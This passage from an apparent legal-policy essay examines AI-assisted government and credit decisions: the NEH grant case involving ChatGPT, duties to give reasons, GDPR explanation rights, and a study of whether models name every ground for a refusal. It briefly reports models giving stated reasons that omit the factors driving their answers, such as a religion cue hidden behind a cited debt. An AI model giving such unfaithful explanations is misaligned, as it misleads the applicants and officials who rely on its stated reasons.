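The government suggested that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this to a comedy character who blamed the devil for everything she did, and to lawyers who blame ChatGPT for the invented cases in their briefs. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers wholesale. The government could not identify a single grant that Fox had decided not to cancel because he read ChatGPT's rationale and disagreed with it. McMahon held that once the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

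In this case DOGE both set the criterion and adopted the model's answers. Another agency might set a neutral criterion, such as scholarly merit, and adopt a model's ranking of proposals in good faith, unaware that the model marks down applicants with certain names. McMahon's wording seems broad enough to make that ranking the agency's own. But her ruling doesn't settle whether the ranking would be unlawful discrimination, because she treated the case as one of explicit classification. Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay", ChatGPT's rationales mentioned race, religion and sex, and Fox defended them under oath. Asked why a documentary about an 1870s massacre of black Americans was DEI, he said that it was "focused on a singular race". There would be no such evidence if a model marked down certain names without mentioning them in its rationales.

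McMahon also had to determine who had decided to cancel the grants, because Congress had given power over grants to the NEH's chairperson and none to DOGE. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", but McMahon did not believe him. He had written at the time that the decision was DOGE's, and DOGE had overruled him. He also could not explain why DOGE kept some grants, such as one about the Revolutionary era in Virginia, and cancelled others. She reasoned that a person who can't explain such choices is not exercising real authority over them.

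This is a practical test for any official who adopts a model's recommendation. If the officer in the café case understood why the pavement was too narrow, she should be able to explain it without the letter in front of her and say how wide the pavement would have to be. The test is weak on its own because an honest official may have forgotten one file among hundreds. It was convincing in McDonald's case because his own email, sent before most of the notices went out, supported the same conclusion.

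The reasons were therefore the government's, but not those of the only official with the power to act on them. Holding a public body responsible for a model's output does not show that the official with the power to decide considered it.

### What the court did and did not decide

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The cancellations violated freedom of speech, because the government had penalised grant holders for viewpoints it disliked and for their perceived association with the previous administration. They also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants.

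She did not rule on the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about cancelled grants, and winning on them would have given the plaintiffs no additional relief. The case therefore does not establish that reasons written by ChatGPT fail the contemporaneous-reasons rule or the State Farm test.

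But the contemporaneous-reasons rule helped expose the use of ChatGPT. The government first presented 27 documents as the full administrative record, but none showed how anyone had chosen the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to produce the rest, reasoning that a court cannot judge an agency by its original grounds if the record omits them. She also allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence. About 3,700 more documents followed, which, together with testimony, revealed the prompt and the spreadsheets.

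Her final order requires the government to withdraw the notices and forbids it to cancel the same grants again on similar grounds. It does not require immediate payment. She is a trial judge, so other judges are free to disagree with her ruling. A separate appeal concerns the parts of the lawsuit about the closing of NEH offices and programmes. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), a statement by one of the plaintiffs, gave 29 May 2026 as the date for argument.

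### How much of the thinking must a person do?

In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) argues that the main lesson of the case is that language models are tools, which agencies should not treat as decision-makers or independent sources of authority. He overstates ChatGPT's role when he writes that its outputs were the basis for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. The lists marked 1,057 as DEI and also drew on the staff's ratings. He is right that the exchange with ChatGPT was unusually good evidence, because officials rarely write down a discriminatory question and keep the answers. An agency that discusses its choices with a model may leave a record like the prosecutors' notes in Foster.

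Calling a model a tool settles who is responsible for it, but not how much an official must do before relying on it. Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that American law plausibly requires real human involvement in making rules. They note, among other arguments, that agencies that base a rule on a mathematical model already have to explain its assumptions and defend it against challenge. By the same logic, they argue, an agency using a language model would have to explain why it chose that model, how it wrote the prompts and why it trusts the results.

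They also argue that the law requires agencies to consider the evidence and the public's comments, and that approving a text without examining it does not count as considering them. They cite a DOGE proposal to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations, which allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written proposal and a hundredth of a second per public comment. They add that officials must not decide on a rule with a closed mind. As far as they know, no court has disqualified anyone under that standard, because people can in principle change their minds, but they suggest that a model's instructions could rule out a change of mind from the start.

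Ascher and Lewis warn that a court might find a rubber-stamped reason "contrived", the word Chief Justice Roberts used in the census case. The comparison fits officials who use a model to draft a justification better than those who use it to recommend a decision. Commerce Secretary Ross knew what he wanted and had staff find a rationale, much as an official might settle on a policy and then have a model write the justification. An official who approves a model's recommendation without reading it may have no hidden motive. The problem is that they have no reason of their own.

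Ascher and Lewis also mention press reports that senior officials at the Department of Transportation plan to use Google's Gemini to draft proposed rules "in a matter of minutes or even seconds". Whether this would be drafting or recommending depends on how much the officials have decided beforehand. If they ask only for a rule on a certain subject, the draft will contain choices about who is exempt, how strict the limits are and when the rule takes effect. Those are recommendations the officials didn't request, and a hurried reader may not recognize them as choices.

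The department includes the safety agency that failed to consider an airbags-only rule in State Farm. Gemini could easily have written a paragraph rejecting that option, which would have made the agency's explanation look more complete even if nobody there had given airbags any more thought. State Farm lets courts infer careful thought from a careful explanation, which made more sense when writing one took people weeks.

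### The case for judging only the result

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, doubt that courts will ask how an agency used a model. If the final rule fits the evidence, responds to the important comments and includes a coherent explanation, they expect a judge to uphold it, unless something outside the rule suggests that the agency relied too heavily on AI. They note that officials already often all but finish a rule before they invite comments, and pay contractors to summarise them.

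Jones and Ünel accept that staff may be unable to confirm that a model's justification reflects how it reached its proposal. Under their approach this hardly matters, because the agency must justify the rule but need not show how the model arrived at it. A sound argument for a safety standard remains sound if a model wrote it. Their reasoning is more persuasive for general rules than for decisions about individuals, since anyone can check an argument about brake performance against the data, while the café owner can't easily check whether the city would have refused someone else.

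They do advise agencies to be careful. An agency that asks a model for three possible standards, with the pros and cons of each, and then picks one is in a stronger position than an agency that adopts a single proposal without further explanation. The official then has a choice to make and explain. But the model still determines the options, and an official who knows the subject only from the model's summary won't notice if a fourth option is missing.

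Their prediction that courts will not look behind the rule also depends on what the administrative record contains. In the NEH case, McMahon took it to include everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. By that definition, the record should include a prompt and its answer if an official relied on them. Challengers would then learn about the model's use without first needing grounds for suspicion. Agencies may resist, for instance by arguing that prompts are like internal drafts, which courts often let them withhold.

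Coglianese, in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, separates tasks by whether anyone can check the model's results. ChatGPT will generate a recommendation, with reasons, that the Environmental Protection Agency lower its limit for ozone in the air from 70 to 60 parts per billion. Coglianese compares this to the confident opinions of some taxi drivers. The agency could not lawfully set the limit on that basis. Officials would still have to review the health evidence, compare the alternatives and write a full account of their judgment. Because the agency sets essentially one national standard for each pollutant, nobody can check the answer by counting how often similar answers have been right.

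Coglianese thinks the law allows an agency to use an AI tool for a repeated task if the agency can show that the tool does the task reliably. In principle, the tool could even help make policy. He says that refusing to use a tool that had proved better than people would itself almost certainly be arbitrary.

Sorting grants by subject is such a task, and Fox could have checked ChatGPT's answers against the staff's ratings. Because he used it only on grants the staff had marked "not applicable", every yes contradicted people who knew the programme. Coglianese describes a similar failure at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where DOGE staff had a model pick out contracts that did not directly support patient care. It apparently flagged some for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its output.

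A tool can be right 99% of the time and still give made-up reasons for its correct answers. So an agency that has validated the tool's results can honestly say that it trusts the tool, but it can't yet say that the reasons in a particular letter produced the decision.

A federal appeals court approved the use of complex computer models as long as "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer". Coglianese quotes this line, as do Ascher and Lewis, but they draw different conclusions from it. Coglianese thinks an agency can meet its responsibility by showing that the tool works, while Ascher and Lewis think officials must also do some of the reasoning themselves. Coglianese's reading seems sufficient if the purpose of giving reasons is to get good decisions. It is less suited to the purpose that Lord Justice Elias put first in Oakley, concentrating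 the decision-maker's mind, because an official who doesn't write the reasons gets much less of that benefit, however good the model is.

### Stricter review for some uses

Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, propose that courts look harder at some uses of AI than at others. They suggest weighing three factors together:

- How much judgment Congress left to the agency. Deciding whether a tobacco product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health" involves many value judgments. Writing a rule that makes companies disclose their use of certain minerals involves fewer, because Congress has already decided that the rule should exist.
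- What the model did. Finding a document or summarising the record calls for less scrutiny than drafting a rule or producing analysis.
- Whether the decision affects people's rights or safety. They give the example of where to house pregnant teenagers who arrived in the country alone.

The experiments on written reasoning give some support to the first factor, because a model's stated reasons may be least connected to its answer on the judgment calls that Congress leaves to agencies. An official can also check a date or a calculation in a model's draft more easily than how the draft weighs hardship against cost.

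The second factor is less secure because an official who decides alone, for her own reasons, may still rely on facts that a model selected. If a model reduces 40,000 comments to two pages and leaves out the one serious objection, the official who reads those pages will never consider it. Ascher and Lewis cite an appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments.

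### Factors the official never sees

In The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, Arvind Salem argues that even careful officials can unknowingly rely on a factor the law rules out if they follow the recommendation of a model that relied on it. Salem compares this to pretext, but an official who gives a pretext knows the real reason, while an official who follows a model may sincerely believe the stated one.

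Courts usually can't see an official's hidden reasons either, so they review the agency's procedures. Salem doubts that this approach should extend to AI. Government has to rely on people but can choose not to use a model. Officials also swear an oath, have legal protection if they expose wrongdoing, and work under laws that open their files to the public. None of that applies to a model, though much of it still applies to the official who uses one. For example, an employee who saw a colleague pasting ChatGPT's answers into a list of cancellations could still report it.

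Salem goes too far when he reasons that because models learn from social media, which contains racist remarks, an agency that uses one is in some respect considering race. People who draft rules have also read racist remarks, but that doesn't show that the remarks affected a given decision. He also writes that an agency "has no way of knowing" exactly what a model considered. Nobody can list everything that influenced an answer, but an agency can at least use counterfactual tests to check the factors it thinks of.

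Most agencies that Salem discusses buy their models from companies, and the licence terms often keep the design and training data secret. Testing a model with altered files doesn't require access to either, but it does require permission to run large numbers of those files through the same version of the model. If the vendor updates the model without notice, earlier results can become worthless. An agency that intends to adopt a model's reasons would therefore benefit from a contract that covers both testing and updates.

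## What people affected by automated decisions must be told

An agency's contract with a vendor may let it test the vendor's model, but a person the agency refuses usually gets only a letter. Laws differ on what that letter must contain. A law may require the reasons that actually produced the decision, reasons the person can act on, or only some kind of explanation.

### Refusal letters in American credit law

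The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders in the United States from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other traits. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives a lender 30 days to tell applicants its decision. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. It can't just say that an applicant fell short of its internal standards or didn't score enough points.

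The Federal Reserve (1999), which wrote the regulation at the time, gave two purposes for this duty to give reasons. A notice helps some applicants identify and fix their credit problems, and it may help expose unlawful discrimination. Helping applicants fix their credit problems calls for a reason they can act on, while exposing discrimination calls for the true reason, even if applicants can do nothing about it.

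The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now runs the regulation and publishes an official commentary. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is a faithfulness requirement, and the commentary works it out for different ways of deciding:

- If a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender may cite only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason. It must disclose "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan.
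- If a person decided, the reasons must come from what that person actually reviewed in the applicant's record.
- If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the scoring system used the same facts.
- If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

Lenders also can't just tick the closest box on a sample form. A post on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, repeats the regulation's example of a lender that considers only references from banks. That lender must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

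The commentary does less to ensure that the reasons are useful. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Most people could guess that, but they would have more trouble with "number of bank accounts", which might mean too many or too few.

Even an honest lender has some choice about which reasons are the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Under one, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who just passed. Under the other, it compares the applicant with everyone who applied. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60:

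| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| Time in current job | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Late payments | 15 | 17 | 21 |
| Savings | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 60 | 75 |

Debts are the main reason under the first method, with a gap of 8 points, and time in the job is the main reason under the second, with a gap of 12. Both reasons are true, but the applicant can't learn from either how far she is from passing. If she brings her debts into line with those of applicants who just passed, she gains 8 points and still falls 7 short.

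A lender that uses a language model has a harder problem, because nothing in the model's output records how much each factor counted against the applicant. The reasons the model writes may leave out a factor that affected the decision, as when Claude Sonnet 4 cited debt in loan decisions that changed with a sentence about religion. The commentary allows other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of the two methods it describes, and it is hard to see how a lender could show this for a model's self-explanation. Rerunning each refused file with one factor changed would be easier to defend, although this method misses facts when several are each enough for a refusal.

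The CFPB once told lenders, in Circular 2022-03, that using a complicated algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, the circular covered lenders that used complex algorithms, including AI, in any aspect of their credit decisions. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against relying on the sample forms when the forms did not list the real reasons.

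The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave three independent grounds for all the withdrawals: it now wanted guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It said much of its guidance had gone beyond the law, but did not single out these two circulars. It also said the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

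Withdrawing guidance does not change the regulation, and the commentary still included the wording about factors "actually considered" in August 2026. But lenders have less reason to expect the bureau to enforce it.

A more important change came from amendments to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, they remove the "effects test", narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restrict special credit programmes. None of these changes alters the refusal letter, but removing the effects test reduces what an applicant can do with it. The test let people challenge a neutral rule that fell much more heavily on one group. Suppose a letter truthfully gives the applicant's postal code as the reason for refusal. Before the amendments, she could have argued that the lender's use of postal codes mostly shut out black applicants. Under the amended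 regulation, she would have to show that the lender treated people differently because of race, or find another law that helps her. According to the National Consumer Law Center, a lawsuit in the federal court in Washington seeks to overturn the amendments.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both companies and public bodies. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to express their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" if they ask for it.

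These rights would be easy to avoid if they did not cover a score that one company calculates and another uses to make a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, told a loan applicant her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender made the decision and SCHUFA only supplied information. The lender, however, could hardly explain a score it had not calculated. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning should apply to a language model whose recommendations officials nearly always follow, though the Court did not consider that case.

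As the law firm Arthur Cox notes, the SCHUFA ruling left open how much information people could demand. The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false, because it did not fit the refusal.

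That court had appointed an expert to work out what the customer needed. The expert wanted the firm to disclose her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The firm would also have to list scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answers. Those scores would have served as comparators, much like the white jurors in Miller-El. The court feared that without some means of checking, any company could give incorrect information and the right would be worthless.

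The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", covering the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company can't meet this duty by handing over a formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it, so the explanation must be useful as well as faithful, which is more than Regulation B requires.

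The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims secrecy must give the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A judge who has the scoring rule can at least compare the company's explanation with it, but the customer may still have to trust the result without being able to check it herself.

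According to the press release, one way to make an explanation intelligible is to state how far different personal data would have changed the result. This method applies the counterfactual test, and it works well for the phone customer if one fact decided her case.

Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers some decisions in which a person has a larger role. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk AI system for a decision that significantly affects someone. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, eligibility for essential benefits and job applications. As Brandes notes, the person affected has a right to an explanation of the system's role and the "main elements" of the decision. An organisation could describe the system's role accurately ("it produced a risk score, which an officer considered") without saying what led to that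 score. Whether it must say more depends on how courts read "main elements". The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR will often matter more.

The Act as passed in 2024 made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set the main duties for them. For the uses that Article 86 covers, the delay could last until December 2027. The proposal did not postpone Article 86 itself, which is in a different chapter. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so the right it gives is difficult to use before the rules for classifying those systems apply. Its practical starting date therefore also depends on the amended timetable.

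### Benefit cuts and teacher scores

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds public bodies but not private lenders. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court required a state to give welfare recipients notice of its reasons, and an effective chance to answer them, before stopping their payments. People need the reasons to point out a wrong fact or a misapplied rule. Three disputes over algorithms show how an explanation can fail to help them do this.

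Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell, the notices did not explain why, and the state at first treated the formula as a trade secret. In K.W. v. Armstrong, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the notices were inadequate. The following year, the trial judge found the formula itself too unreliable to satisfy due process. The state had discarded most of the past records it gathered to build the formula because of errors and gaps. Even a notice that accurately described the calculation would not have revealed this to recipients.

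Houston's school district rated teachers with a commercial program that estimated how much each had raised pupils' test scores. It planned to dismiss those who rated poorly. The company kept its code secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. The district did not check them. Correcting one teacher's score could change the scores of others, so the district would not rerun the analysis just to fix a mistake. In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), a federal judge held that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. The parties then settled.

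The judge thought the proper remedy for such secrecy was to strike down the policy and keep the company's secrets protected. The CJEU would instead have a court or regulator examine the secrets. The American approach gives a public body a strong incentive to buy a system it can explain, but that incentive depends on the threat of losing the system.

In 2016, Arkansas switched to an algorithm for deciding how much home care disabled people received. Nurses asked each person a long series of questions, and the algorithm used the answers to assign a category that set the person's hours. Nurses who thought the hours were too low could no longer raise them. The Regulatory Review describes an amputee who lost hours because the patient had no "foot problems". This was literally true of the missing foot, so the patient had no wrong fact to correct. The mistake was in the rule, which the patient could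 not see. Lawyers for the recipients later found errors in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy.

The state courts stopped Arkansas from using the method because officials had adopted it without proper public notice. The courts did not have to decide what each person's letter should have explained. The case concerns the law on making rules, though it is often cited alongside the due process decisions.

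Under due process, whether an explanation exposes errors thus matters more than how it is worded. Houston could have truthfully told each teacher that a low score was the reason for dismissal. That would have explained the district's decision faithfully, but it would not have helped the teacher find out whether the score was wrong.

### A family with two problems

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* deals with a simpler situation, in which the rules are public, the facts are correct and a language model only has to explain the result. In its main example, a family applying for public housing has net assets above $100,000 and owns a home suitable for them to live in. Federal rules bar families for either reason. Given the rules and the application, Google's Gemma-4-12B wrote that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation.

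The explanation is true. The family spends the excess, applies again and gets a second refusal, this time because of the home. The first letter cost them their savings and months of waiting. These are all the combinations:

| Assets over the limit | Owns a suitable home | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refused |
| No | Yes | Refused |
| Yes | No | Refused |
| No | No | No bar on these grounds |

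An appeal on one ground fails in the same way. Suppose the housing authority had overvalued the family's assets, which were really worth $80,000. The family could prove the error and still be refused on another ground.

If a federal agency made the decision, the contemporaneous-reasons rule would give the family some protection, because the agency generally could not defend its refusal in court by pointing to a home it never mentioned. But even if the family defeated the agency's stated ground in court, the agency could refuse again because of the home when the case came back. If the law allowed no other result, the court might uphold the refusal without sending the case back.

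The paper calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. For example, advising a student to apply for a different kind of grant from the one they want does not count as recourse. To be recourse-valid, an explanation must name at least one fact from every ground that is sufficient for refusal on its own.

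Stating one ground is sometimes enough to show an applicant what to change. Imagine a benefit that excludes people who both work full-time and have savings, and also people who both work full-time and live with their parents. Someone refused on both grounds can remove both by working fewer hours, and a letter that fully states either ground will mention their full-time work. The public housing grounds have no fact in common, so stating one is never enough.

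### Why changing one fact at a time finds nothing

By the counterfactual test, neither the family's assets nor its home made any difference to the refusal, although together they explain it completely. If an auditor lowers the assets below the limit and reruns the application, it is still refused. It is also refused if the auditor restores the assets and removes the home.

The usual measure of necessity is the share of refusals that disappear when one fact changes and everything else stays the same. The rules refuse this family in 100 of 100 runs with high assets and in 100 of 100 with low assets, so the necessity of the assets is zero. The same calculation gives zero for the home.

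The same-decision test from Mt. Healthy has this weakness too. An employer with two sufficient reasons for a dismissal, one lawful and one not, can truthfully say that it would have dismissed the employee even without the unlawful reason.

Advice modelled on the CJEU's example could make matters worse. If a housing authority told the family how changing one fact at a time would affect the result, it would accurately report that neither having lower assets nor selling the home would help. The family might conclude that there was some other, perhaps improper, reason for the refusal.

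An auditor can avoid this problem in two ways. One is to start with an eligible family and add a single fact. If adding high assets turns the approval into a refusal, high assets are sufficient for refusal, whatever else is in the file. The other is to change several facts together. Changing both assets and home reverses the refusal, although changing either one alone did not.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of facts. A file with ten yes-or-no facts has 1,023 possible combinations of changes. If a language model's answers vary and an auditor runs each combination 100 times, the auditor needs more than 100,000 runs for a single applicant. When a decision follows written rules, a program can work out every sufficient ground from the rules without this testing. This is a strong practical reason to make decisions by explicit rules wherever the law already consists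 of them.

### How well models named every ground

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tests language models on seven sets of rules. Four control access to documents, code and computing resources, and three cover American food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. For each set, a program checked every possible combination of facts and found all the grounds for each refusal. The study drew 60 refusals from each set, 30 with several grounds and 30 with one, for a total of 420.

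It then had 20 models explain refusals, answering each prompt five times. The smaller models explained all 420 refusals, and the larger ones explained only those with several grounds. Across all variations of the instructions, the models produced 141,750 explanations. Another language model identified the facts each explanation cited. On 200 explanations that the author labelled by hand, that model and the author agreed 95% of the time about whether the explanation offered a way out.

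The problem is common in the rules themselves. In six of the seven rule sets, a single correct reason was not enough for at least 95% of refusals that had several separate grounds. The exception was a rule set for a code repository, where the grounds always shared a fact.

The models' results depended heavily on their size and on whether they reasoned first. On refusals with several grounds, their usual explanations offered a way out this often:

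| Models | Share of explanations offering a way out |
|---|---|
| 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |
| Four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
| Five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% to 99% |

Letting four of the open models reason at length raised their scores from 40–77% to 89–99%. But refusals with four or more grounds remained difficult, and the commercial models averaged only 84% on them. A wrong impression may do the most harm in these cases, because the person must wait again after each failed application.

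Checking that a reason is true does not show whether acting on it would change the decision, so an agency that reviews its letters only for accuracy would pass the public housing letter. The study found 17,859 explanations that stated one ground completely, and in 37% of cases a person who acted on the explanation would still have been refused. Three models acting as judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a high mark for correctness. But even the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, only gave the higher mark to an explanation that would work over one that wouldn't 62% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna was right 97% of the time, and a weaker judge was right 67% of the time.

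The simplest remedy was to ask for every rule that caused the refusal, which raised the scores of all 14 open models that had been below 90% by 14 to 61 percentage points. The letters also got longer, and most of the small models cited more facts that had nothing to do with the refusal. Asking three small models to say what the person should change made almost no difference. Giving those three models a complete list of the grounds worked best, with an average score of 95%.

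An explanation can also name the right facts and still give bad advice. In the study, an explanation counts as a success if some change to the facts it names would lead to approval, even if the explanation suggests a different change. The changes that three small models actually proposed led to approval for only 17% to 21% of explanations. For 13 models writing directly to the applicant, the figure ranged from 8% to 56%.

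The study counts every combination of facts as equally likely, so it can't show how many real applicants have several problems at once. It also simplifies the rules, for instance by assuming that everyone who applies for food assistance lives alone. But the family's difficulty follows from the logic of the two rules, regardless of the sample.

Under the three benefit programmes, between 45% and 86% of refusals with several grounds rested on facts, such as citizenship, that a person can't reasonably change for the sake of an application. A helpful letter would explain this and direct the person towards challenging the decision or looking elsewhere. The study did not measure whether models do this.

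### What a person needs in order to object

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. The family needs more than a true statement about their assets to do that.

They first need the facts the authority used, including the valuation and its source, because an error in these may be the easiest to prove. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, partly meets this need. From 1 January 2027, an organisation that lets an automated system materially influence a decision about housing, credit, jobs, benefits or several other matters must, within 30 days, write to anyone it turns down. It must explain the system's role and how to request the types and sources of personal data used. People can have incorrect data corrected, but the law does not require anyone to correct a score or prediction.

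People affected by a decision also need to be told the rule, because the facts may be right but the rule wrong or misapplied, as happened with the amputee in Arkansas. The rule must be explained in a way they can understand, and the CJEU was right that a formula alone seldom does this. Colorado's statute is weaker here than Regulation B because it requires a description of the decision and the system's role but does not expressly require the principal reasons.

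Third, they need every ground that would be enough for a refusal, or at least a warning that more than one applies. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* recommends this for benefits decisions. Regulation B is less clear. Its commentary forbids lenders to omit a principal reason and requires them to disclose a fact that triggered automatic refusal, which suggests that a lender with two such facts must name both. But it also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, which encourages short lists. That advice makes sense for a points system, where the tenth factor may have lowered the applicant's score by only half a point. It doesn't make sense when each ground is enough for a refusal, because an applicant who fixed the four listed grounds would still be refused on a fifth.

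The best argument against full disclosure is that it helps people get around the rules. The paper accepts this argument for computer access, where a list of every obstacle would help an intruder. Colorado likewise exempts information that would compromise fraud prevention. The argument is weak for eligibility rules that the government has already published, since the family could have read the rule about homes if they had known to look for it.

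Finally, people affected by a decision need to reach someone who can change the result. Brandes says of his own proposal that a good record makes a challenge possible but does not create a right to challenge or a procedure for doing so. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that must send users statements of reasons must also tell them how to seek redress.

Colorado defines the reviewer's job in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, look at the primary evidence, and have access to the principal factors behind the system's output without defaulting to that output. This would rule out the officer who signs 300 recommendations a day and an Arkansas nurse with no power to change the hours. But the applicant is entitled to less information than the reviewer, and may have to argue without knowing those factors.

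The limits on this right could matter more than the definition. Organisations must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and people can't sue under the law because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has adopted implementing rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. The statute also excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If such a tool leaves out the only document showing that the family's home is unfit to live in, the official and the family may never learn that the document mattered.

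## What follows when an explanation fails

When an American court finds that an agency explained its decision badly, it seldom grants the licence or benefit the challenger sought. It normally remands the case to the agency, which may reach the same result again with better reasons.

### The second Chenery decision

The SEC did this after it lost Chenery I. The reorganised company asked it to let the managers convert their preferred shares like everyone else, and in February 1945 the SEC refused. An appeals court overturned the refusal, believing that the 1943 ruling had settled the matter. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the SEC in Chenery II. Justice Murphy wrote that the Court had held only that the first order could not stand on the reasons the SEC gave for it, and that the agency had taken "an erroneous, rather than a final, turn".

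This time the SEC reasoned from the powers managers hold during a reorganisation, rather than relying on old court decisions about trustees. It said that managers control a company's accounts and dividends as well as the reorganisation plan, and could use these powers to keep the share price low while they were buying. It accepted that these managers had acted in good faith but would not make an exception for that, because probing the "mental processes" of company officers would be slow and difficult, and nobody could realistically prove that such purchases had done no harm. Murphy held that the SEC was entitled to make this judgment whether or not the Court agreed with it.

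Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Frankfurter, who had written the 1943 opinion. Jackson pointed out that the order, the evidence and the statute had not changed. If an agency could win this way, he wrote, judicial review was "a hopeless formality for the litigant". He also mocked the Court for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem that, by the Court's own account, the SEC had never faced.

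Deacon (2024) notes in *Chenery II Revisited* that law students study *Chenery II* to learn that agencies may make policy through individual cases as well as general rules. The case is also a clear example of a remand that changed only the agency's reasons.

The SEC's second order relied on much the same argument its lawyers had made in 1943, when the Court refused to consider it. The SEC may have believed the argument all along and expressed it badly, or it may have wanted the result and adopted the argument most likely to survive review. The order would read the same either way. The remand made accountable officials look at the question again and take responsibility for the answer, but a judge could not tell from the new order whether they had seriously considered changing their minds. Better evidence of that would be that the agency had gathered new facts, brought in someone who had not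 worked on the first decision, or seriously examined another outcome.

### Whether the old decision stays in force

A court that remands a case must also decide whether to set the old decision aside in the meantime, a step American lawyers call vacatur. Appeals courts commonly weigh the seriousness of the error against the disruption that vacatur would cause. Vacatur can matter a great deal to someone whose payments an agency has stopped, but it may do little for someone refused a licence, who still has none until the agency decides again.

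Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, considers what courts should do when they find a flaw in an AI system that decides claims in bulk. Setting aside every decision could leave millions of people uncertain about their claims, including many the flaw didn't affect. Caputo thinks remand without vacatur, which sends the decisions back to the agency but leaves them in force, may often work better, especially if the flaw is procedural. If the system has systematically refused eligible people, he thinks the court may have to set the decisions aside. Courts could also order a specific repair or an outside audit.

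Rerunning the model could make this choice less drastic. If a system misread one medical form, the agency could correct the entry, rerun every refused claim that included the form, and reopen those whose results changed.

### Sending a case back to a model

It took the SEC about two years to decide again. A model needs seconds, and it can write a rationale for whichever result someone asks it to defend. A court that remands a model's decision would therefore have to say what the agency must actually do:

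- The agency could ask the model to explain the same refusal better. Nothing about the refusal can change, so this only invites a post-hoc rationalisation.
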